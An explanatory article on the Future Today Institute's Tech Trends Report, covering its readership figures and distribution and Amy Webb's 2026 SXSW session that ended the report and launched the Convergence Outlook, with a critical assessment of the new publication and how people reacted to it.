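| Date | Claim | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | More than 6 million | Views, all years together |
| September 2018 | More than 7.5 million | Views, all years together |
| March 2019 | More than 7.5 million | Views, all years together |
| 2020 | More than 8 million | Views, all years together |
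| March 2021 | More than 10 million | Views, all years together |
| 2022 | More than 1 million | Downloads a year |
| 2023 | More than 1 million | Downloads a year |
| 2024 | 1 million | Downloads a year |
| 2026 | Millions | Readers a year |

The first figure comes from Webb's letter in the *2018 Tech Trends Report*, and the 2023 figure comes from the Future Today Institute's *Live at SXSW* (2023). All the figures came from the publisher, and no outside body audited them.

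A view may be only a click and a download may never be opened, while a reader has presumably read something. Views rose by about four million between early 2018 and March 2021, or 1.3 million a year. This is close to the later claim of a million downloads, so the firm may have mostly renamed its measure rather than changed what it counted. The download figure also hardly changed in three years, which suggests that the firm was repeating a stock phrase.

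A million downloads could mean far fewer than a million people. Once the report came in 14 volumes, someone who downloaded each one separately might count as 14 downloads, and at that rate a million downloads would be about 71,000 people. But the firm could not count the copies that readers shared, which the licence allowed. "Millions of readers" a year is the boldest claim and would need better evidence than the earlier figures provide.

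### Who passed it on

People in many trades shared the report, which is better evidence of real use, though it doesn't show how many people used it. The 4A's, the American advertising agencies' association, recommended it to members in *2021 Tech Trends Report* (2021). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg based advice for technology companies on the 2024 launch and encouraged those with questions about privacy or AI law to download the report's executive summary. A guest on the podcast episode *Technology Trends with Greg Tirico* called the 2024 edition the best replacement yet for Mary Meeker's internet trends report, a well-known yearly survey that seemed to have stopped in 2019. The episode's notes called the 2024 edition's length "ridiculous" and thanked the Future Today Institute for the licence.

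Copies also appeared abroad. The University of São Paulo put the 2019 edition on its course website, a Swiss marketing magazine hosted the 2025 summary, and a Chilean bookseller listed the 2020 edition.

At SXSW 2024, the Brazilian bank Itaú sponsored Portuguese and Spanish translations of the main sessions, including Webb's. The sponsorship covered the festival's programme as a whole, so the translations are better evidence of the Latin American audience SXSW hoped to reach than of the report's readership. But Webb did greet the early risers from Brazil before she began her talk.

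## The 2026 session that ended the report

Webb ended the series at SXSW on 14 March 2026, in a session that was supposed to launch the next edition. SXSW's *Amy Webb Launches 2026 Emerging Tech Trend Report* (2025) lists the session as an hour long, starting at 9:45 that Saturday morning. Demolition had closed the festival's usual convention centre, so sessions took place in hotel ballrooms around the city. Creative Salon's correspondent queued for two hours to get in.

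Webb came on stage in a black cloak, to funeral music, and declared the report dead. In her eulogy, she argued that isolated trends can't explain a world where everything collides at once (Turtschan, 2026, *Connection in the Age of Emotional Outsourcing*). Midway through the session, the University of Texas marching band stormed the stage to introduce the report's replacement, the Convergence Outlook (Harris, 2026, *SXSW 2026 day four*).

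Webb then focused on three themes: human augmentation, unlimited labor and emotional outsourcing. Emotional outsourcing means turning to machines for comfort, approval and company. In her account, people first use a machine in place of a person, then come to depend on it, and eventually find it so ordinary that they stop noticing it. Whoever owns the machine can then influence how people feel before they vote or buy anything. Webb also showed scenarios for 2031. In *Convergence is Not the Hard Part*, Rudden recalled that one included "end-stage capitalism" and another an economy of "contribution credits".

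### Why Webb ended the series

Webb explained the decision on 19 March in Masters of Scale's *Trends are not enough*. She said the world was changing so fast that a static report was "basically not relevant anymore" as soon as it came out. That is true of some entries, such as those on pending laws. But the firm had always defined a trend as sustained change, and a list of such changes should stay relevant for more than a year.

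She also argued that people who watch only trends get distracted by whatever is fashionable. Her example was Foursquare and similar apps, which let people announce where they were and collect digital badges. Many observers thought the badges were the trend, but the lasting change was the use of location in phones and social networks. The example is good, but it supports choosing trends more carefully, since location services fit the firm's own definition of a trend very well. Webb had also been telling audiences since at least 2018 that trends were only a beginning, so this argument doesn't explain why she ended the report in 2026.

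Webb's broadest reason for ending the report came from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote in 1942 about "creative destruction", the process by which new products and companies keep displacing old ones, remaking the economy from within. Webb applied this to individual organisations, advising them to dismantle what made them successful before the market does. In her letter introducing FTSG's *Convergence Outlook*, she called the trends report "a once-great idea worth destroying".

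However, FTSG gave up fairly little by ending the report, which it had distributed for free, and it kept the consulting business that paid for it. Webb's example of a company that acted in time is the Norwegian news group Schibsted, which decided in the 1990s that print advertising would probably not survive the internet. By her account, Schibsted carried on with the business it knew while it built a digital advertising business. Her example supports starting a replacement early more than it supports ending the original.

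Saggese (2026), a consultant at the firm, gave a more ordinary reason in *How to Use the Convergence Outlook in Your Next Strategy Session*: most leaders get a few talking points from the trend reports they read, perhaps add a slide or two to a presentation, and move on. This may be the most convincing explanation, given that one edition ran to 1,000 pages.

### What the Convergence Outlook contains

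FTSG defines a convergence as several trends, forces and uncertainties that interact, so that their combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects and often different in kind. It adds four rules. Convergences:

- change whole systems, across several fields at once
- create something new, which arrives suddenly even though all the parts were visible
- shift power and value from some organisations to others
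- are hard to reverse, because the systems involved reinforce one another

According to FTSG, convergences happen all the time but sometimes cluster in a "convergence cycle". The firm names three past cycles: the industrial revolution, the American-led order after the Second World War, and the spread of the commercial internet in the late 1990s. It lists seven conditions that make a cycle possible, including cheap experimentation, porous boundaries between industries and a loss of faith in existing institutions. The firm believes a new cycle has begun, and in Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Convergence*, Webb called AI its foundation.

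Webb's argument depends mostly on the claim about a new cycle, because that claim distinguishes 2026 from the years when a trends report was still worth publishing. The claim is hard to test because FTSG does not say how cheap experiments must be, or how porous the boundaries, before a condition counts as met.

The Outlook runs to about 317 pages, under a third of the length of the last trends report. A Chinese research site hosts its opening pages as FTSG's *2026年融合展望* (2026). After an introduction come about 40 pages on the "global operating environment", which cover technology, economics, geopolitics, society and climate. Ten convergences follow, in five sections that Business Data Solutions' *FTSG — Convergence Outlook 2026* lists in full:

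| Section | Convergence | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Power Is Physical Again | Compute Shock | Demand for AI outruns chips, power and cooling |
| | Polycompute | Different kinds of computing hardware |
| When Machines Take the Wheel | Agentic Economies and Post-Search Internet | AI agents search and shop for people |
| | The New Labor Equation | Robots and AI agents take over routine work |
| A World That Watches Back | Human Augmentation | Enhancements to the body become consumer goods |
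| | The Corporate Panopticon | Many companies watch people through everyday devices |
| When Systems Become Alive | Living Intelligence | AI, sensors and biotechnology combine |
| | Programmable Biology | Scientists design enzymes, crops and materials |
| Who We Turn To Now | Autonomous Care | AI does care work |
| | Emotional Outsourcing | People seek comfort from machines |

To help readers make decisions, each section offers scenarios that trace indirect effects, lists of actions to pause, speed up or rethink, and "no-regrets moves", steps worth taking whichever future arrives. Each convergence ends with the key uncertainties that could speed it up or stall it. In a closing part, "The Work Our Report Can't Do For You", readers consider how much time their organisation has and whether it is "the wrong kind of ready". An assessment on FTSG's site places the organisation in one of four quadrants,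 according to whether it can act on what it sees or is only getting better informed.

Saggese recommends starting with the operating environment and then reading one section at a time. Readers fill in a form to get a download link for the Outlook by email, much as they did for the 2025 edition.

### Compute shock, from its parts to a plan

Compute shock is the gap between the demand for AI and the physical equipment needed to run it. In Masters of Scale's *The deep AI shifts that will reshape our lives*, Webb named its main parts:

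- rapid growth in the work that people want AI to do, or at least in expectations of it
- specialised chips, with fragile supply chains and political disputes over them
- shortages of computer memory
- electric power, including the lines that carry it to data centres
- heat, and the water that many data centres use to remove it

One of these parts shows how the firm builds on a single observation. In October 2026, Sam Jordan and Steven Buxbaum recalled on FTSG's blog that in November 2021 the firm had noticed Microsoft hiring for nuclear technology, which seemed strange at the time. By 2025 that signal had become a trend in the firm's reporting, the return of nuclear power to supply AI. The Outlook treats power as one of several constraints and focuses on how they interact. Easing one shortage can make another worse. For example, a company that installs more chips needs more electricity,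 nearly all of which turns into heat that it must then remove.

FTSG concludes that computing will move to places with power, water and political permission, and that the internet will split into regional blocs as a result. Webb called the most apocalyptic fears about data centres' water use "somewhat overblown", because there are other ways to cool machines, and thought the shortage might even produce useful climate technology. In her view, the United States is paying for the research without a plan, while China is building the infrastructure that will let its whole population use the results.

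Saggese suggests turning this into a decision by checking an existing plan against the uncertainties to see where the organisation is exposed if one of them goes the wrong way. Suppose a bank plans to hand most of its customer service to AI. If a lack of power keeps computing scarce in its region, the service could cost far more than budgeted. Using software that can run on several suppliers' machines would be a no-regrets move, since it helps the bank negotiate prices even if no shortage comes.

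The exercise is useful, but compute shock fits the firm's theory awkwardly. Shortages usually ease as investment catches up, so it isn't obvious that this one is hard to reverse. Electricity is a bigger problem. One of FTSG's seven conditions for a convergence cycle is that power systems can support rapid expansion "without immediate constraint", but Webb described power as a "binding constraint" on AI. If she is right, the new cycle doesn't meet that condition.

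### A new publication or a new name?

On the podcast Pioneers of AI, Rana el Kaliouby discussed compute shock with Webb and also asked whether the Outlook was just a rebranded trends report. Webb answered that a trend is a single development with a direction, whereas a convergence spans several fields and influences who will hold power. She said the firm still tracks more than 1,000 trends as building blocks for its other work, but described the Outlook itself as "pure analysis".

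Much of the firm's language suggests a smaller change. On its home page, FTSG tells readers that they are still getting its research and that "what's changed is our framing". Saggese called the Outlook the "new evolution of our annual report".

The framing wasn't entirely new either. The "supercycle" of 2024 was about three technologies speeding one another up, and living intelligence was the first takeaway of the 2025 edition. Silicon Hills News described the 2025 launch as an assessment of "technology convergences". Apparently towards the end of 2025, FTSG paid to publish Webb's article *The 5 convergences that will redefine business* on Fortune's site. In it, she wrote that convergences, "not isolated trends", would define the next era. The article's concepts of living intelligence, unlimited labor and the post-search internet all reappeared in the Outlook or its launch.

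Webb's main complaint about the old report also applies to the Outlook. It is a long, static document with a year in its title, and developments in AI, energy and geopolitics will make parts of it outdated just as quickly.

Still, the contents have changed. The Outlook replaces hundreds of short entries with ten subjects, most of them covered in more than 20 pages, and gives economics and politics their own chapters. A convergence, unlike a trend, includes uncertainties by definition, so the firm can now openly discuss speculative ideas as things that may not happen. This also makes its claims even harder to check, because the firm can always attribute a stalled convergence to one of the uncertainties it listed.

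Some readers will also miss the old format, because a book about ten large shifts is a poor substitute for a reference work. In the 2025 edition, for example, a lawyer could find two pages on Brazil's AI bill.

On balance, the Outlook is a thorough redesign of an annual report rather than a new kind of publication, and FTSG's claim that it is "the first of its kind" goes too far. Two days before Webb's session, SXSW's *Technology Convergence* (2026) offered executives a workshop that drew on an existing report by the World Economic Forum. The second edition of that report, the World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence* (2026), came out in April and is mainly about combinations of technologies, so FTSG can fairly say that its own definition is wider.

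### How people reacted

Most of the published reactions came from people in marketing and advertising, and they were favourable. Harris, who runs a media company, thought the theatrics "made a serious point". *A Look Back at SXSW in Austin*, from the digital marketing trade fair DMEXCO, compared convergences to storms. The advertising agency VML built its festival report, *SXSW 2026*, around the idea and repeated that the world moves too fast for static trend reports. None of them tested the argument, though the podcast Future Around & Find Out found convergence in exhibits across the festival as well as in Webb's talk, with examples including robot footballers and powered trousers.

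Rudden, who runs an AI company, was more critical. Rudden called the Outlook "good work" and accepted its account of the economy, but objected that Webb treats social problems as the background to technological change when those problems determine how the change turns out. On this view, other people first failed the lonely teenager who talks to an AI boyfriend, and the teenager uses the technology to make up for it. Rudden also doubted that everyone can follow Webb's call to take charge of the future. Rudden wrote that worry about money alone can lower a person's IQ by 13 points, and that a parent in that state has little attention left for creative destruction.

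The objection is fair as applied to the talk, which was addressed to everyone in the room. It applies less to the Outlook, which FTSG wrote for executives. Rudden's remark about investors reading the Outlook "at $10,000 a seat" is misleading, since anyone who gives FTSG an email address can download it.

Webb's evidence on emotional outsourcing deserves more doubt than it received. She told el Kaliouby that between 30 and 50 percent of Americans, depending on the study, had used ChatGPT for mental health, and concluded that a language model was now the country's largest provider of mental health care. But that figure includes people who once asked a chatbot about a bad week, which few people would call mental health care.

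### Since the launch

Webb has kept to the theme. MIT Technology Review listed her 45-minute session, *Convergence* (2026), on the programme for one of its events in September 2026. On 1 October she told a Fortune conference that large companies were putting "enormous amounts of capital" into AI trials without a strategy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top futurist Amy Webb sees Fortune 500 firms suffering from 'learned helplessness'*). She said many of the trials end up as orphaned projects, while frustrated employees build their own tools. She advised companies to aim for flexibility and said she had not yet seen a large one set itself up for it.

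Neither FTSG nor SXSW appears to have announced a second Outlook or a session by Webb for the March 2027 festival. But FTSG calls the 2026 Outlook its "first edition", which suggests it intends to publish another.
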